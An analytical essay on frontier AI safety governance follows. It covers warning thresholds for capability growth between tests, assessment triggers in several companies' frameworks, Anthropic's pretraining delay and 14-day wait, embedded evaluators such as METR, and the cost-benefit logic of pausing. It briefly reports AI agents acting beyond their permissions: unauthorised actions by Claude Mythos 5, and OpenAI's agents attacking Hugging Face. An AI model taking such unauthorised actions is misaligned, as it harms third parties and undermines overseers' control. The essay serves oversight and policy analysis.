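A system keeps improving between tests. Suppose a developer measures the time horizon of its best model every three months. Before the next test, the horizon can grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or 1.7, if it doubles every four months, and by 2^(3/2), or 2.8, if it doubles every two. A developer who wants safeguards in place before the horizon reaches 40 hours should raise the alarm when the measured horizon reaches 24 hours in the slower case, or 14 hours in the faster one.

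These figures assume that the safeguards are ready the moment the alarm goes off. In practice staff have to analyse the result and build the protections while training goes on. If D is the danger level, I the interval between tests, R the time needed to respond and d the doubling time, the warning level is

W = D / 2^((I + R)/d).

With a danger level of 40 hours and a test every three months, the formula gives:

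| Doubling time | Warning level, immediate response | Warning level, three months to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24 hours | 14 hours |
| 2 months | 14 hours | 5 hours |

The margin relies on a forecast of the pace, so it may be too small if progress exceeds the forecast. Suppose the developer has assumed a doubling every four months and set the warning level at 24 hours. A model that reaches 23 hours does not trigger a warning, but if the doubling time has fallen to two months, the horizon could be 65 hours at the next test, far beyond the danger level. When there are signs that the pace has doubled, the developer should immediately start testing twice as often. A test every six weeks would bring growth between tests back to a factor of 1.7.

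The warning level needs a further margin for measurement error, but that margin can become too wide to be useful. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval up to 66 hours, so the true horizon could plausibly have been 5.5 times the estimate. On AISI's hacking tasks, a larger token budget multiplied the horizon by about seven. Dividing a 14-hour warning level by both factors gives about 22 minutes, which leading models passed long ago, so every current model would trigger the warning. It is better to reduce the errors, by adding longer tasks and testing at realistic budgets, than to cover them all with a wider margin.

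Without an early warning, a company may not identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. Zinner reports that Anthropic disclosed this risk in its share prospectus of 26 October 2026. A week later, Anthropic added that this had already happened. In its policy, the company suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, "may be sensible", but it does not set any.

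### When the rules call for a new test

Anthropic used to base the timing of its tests on measured progress. From October 2024, its policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in method, so twice the computation used twice as efficiently counts as a fourfold rise.

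Anthropic lengthened the interval for post-training improvements, previously three months, to avoid rushed work. Anthropic (2026) records that one round of tests under the old rule finished three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation, and that some tests lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. The company also dropped a requirement for a sixfold buffer, a safety margin between current models and a dangerous threshold. In one subject, its tests had not been designed to establish that buffer, and Anthropic said it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques.

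One advantage of the fourfold rule was that tests came sooner when progress sped up. Anthropic's current policy uses a ninefold rise in effective compute per year as an example of a baseline pace. A fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months at that pace, and less than four months at double the pace, which is an 81-fold rise per year.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this system with risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months. At the doubled pace, effective compute would rise ninefold in six months, but the reporting schedule would not automatically shorten. The policy partly makes up for this by requiring a separate analysis when Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also requires one within 30 days if Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks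 than those models. The policy doesn't define "significantly", and the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that finding, not when it first uses the model.

Other frameworks use different triggers. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with 2025 editions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its rules.

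| Framework | What triggers a new assessment | What follows an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A report every three to six months; a significantly more capable public model or a significantly riskier internal one | Published analysis and planned safeguards; a delay only under certain competitive conditions |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a major new agent, a significant change in how people can use a model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level |
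| Google DeepMind | Regular early-warning tests, with an alert threshold below each critical capability level | An assessment of how close the model is to that level, then a response plan |
| EU code | A full assessment before release; lighter tests at points the provider sets in advance, for example by time or training computation | Further safeguards, restriction or withdrawal if the provider can't show that the risk is acceptable |

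Google DeepMind's alert threshold is a warning level because a model should trigger it before it can reach the critical level between two tests. OpenAI's framework comes closest to treating an unexpected gain as a trigger. But staff can hardly apply its word "unexpectedly" consistently unless someone has written down what they expected. The EU code partly addresses this by calling for providers to estimate when their models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far.

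### When Anthropic would delay

A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. The current policy instead relies largely on a public roadmap of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the goals are explicitly not hard commitments, although Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

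The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two cases, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. In one, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and delay until it can, unless it loses its lead. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, but it has not promised to.

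The reason given is that a careful company that stops alone may let companies with weaker protections set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it means the commitment would not bind a company in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and some are less careful. An alarm would then lead to more analysis and some planned safeguards, and management would decide the rest.

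If a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete copy. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI faced this kind of decision in August 2026, before it released GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements.

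OpenAI put stronger protections around Astra 25 days before it confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. If it had waited for that finding, which came on 1 September, staff would have worked with the model without those protections in the meantime. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The company began to release it on 3 September, but kept the full hacking ability for a small group of testers.

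*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic was responding to something a model had done, whereas OpenAI paused over Astra because of an estimate of what a model might be able to do.

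### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, external evaluators inside companies, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI generally. He also described steps Anthropic was taking on its own.

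Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, and needed time above all to protect the weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times adds that Anthropic moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

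The other new step was the 14-day wait, which begins when training ends and does not apply to alignment and security work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls the wait a small first step towards a speed limit. He proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law.

The wait will probably slow research very little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 10 per cent faster, a 14-day wait would set them back by less than a day and a half, and a 90-day wait by about eight days. If it would make them twice as fast, the same waits would set them back by 7 and 45 days, so the wait slows research more as self-improvement speeds up. At today's pace, its main benefit is time to examine a model before it influences its successor.

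### Whether outsiders can check a delay

The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when the work on security and alignment is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company might have finished pretraining one generation and moved its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were fake.

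There is some evidence that the delay is real. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. But this doesn't show how much sooner the run could otherwise have started.

The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because the rule depends on how Anthropic itself separates capabilities research from safety research. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge the distinction, but Tech Trenches notes that he does not say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log. Amodei also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

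An evaluator inside the company could make both measures much easier to verify. Before a delay, the company could give the evaluator a dated copy of its training schedule and the standard for ending the delay. The evaluator could then compare the schedule with the records of what the computers ran. For the 14-day wait, the company could log every job that uses the new model and the job's purpose. If 2 per cent of the jobs broke the rule, a random sample of 150 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The check would still miss any job the company failed to log.

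### The case for embedded evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six independent evaluators from METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to find risks before they harm the public. Like a large bank, a company that trains models knows its own risks better than any outside observer does. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says the aim is to narrow the gap between what the company knows about its models and what its overseers know.

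Anthropic argues that such an arrangement works only if evaluators have the skill to notice when a test has gone wrong, financial and operational independence, access that includes information about how the company trained its models, and freedom to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

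METR has better terms than most outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. But METR still has no access to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged material. Anthropic also chose its own evaluator, which a bank doesn't do with its examiners.

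Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. They would have to read the internal reports of a whole company while designing tests of their own, and some things would go unreviewed. This is a good objection to a general audit, but it has less force against narrow questions, such as whether a training run began in January, which a small team can settle with the right records.

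Zvi Mowshowitz warns on his blog, thezvi, that the results of tests and audits may not be enforceable. An evaluator who finds that a company has ignored its own warning level can tell the public but can't stop the training run. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for a regulator that can impose penalties. Amodei's proposed law would give a government agency similar powers, including blocking a model that crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards.

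### Who pays for a mistake

The developer bears most of the direct losses from a false alarm, including sales, staff time and perhaps its lead. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers also wait longer for a better model, as do security teams that would have used it to find flaws before attackers did. If a less careful company takes the lead in the meantime, the public may also end up less safe.

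A missed gain mostly harms people other than the developer. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's decisions about them.

Suppose a pause would cost the developer $1 billion, and a gain that is real and dangerous would cause $50 billion of damage, half of which the pause would prevent. For society as a whole, the pause is worth its cost if the chance that the gain is real and dangerous exceeds 4 per cent, since 4 per cent of $25 billion is $1 billion. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, pausing saves it money only when the chance exceeds 40 per cent. Between 4 and 40 per cent, a developer that considers only its own costs will carry on when it ought to pause.

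Liability can narrow that range by making the developer pay for more of the damage. Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone isn't enough. A rule that makes every frontier developer wait also helps, because each one then loses less ground to competitors by pausing. Tech Trenches objects that a large company can afford to comply with such rules far more easily than a small one trying to catch up.

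Cheaper measures need less evidence. Suppose the developer could prevent the same damage by restricting access for a few weeks, at a cost of $50 million. That would be worth doing for society at a probability of 0.2 per cent, and for the developer at 2 per cent. A developer can therefore restrict access after one surprising score, while it gathers the evidence it would need to justify stopping a training run.
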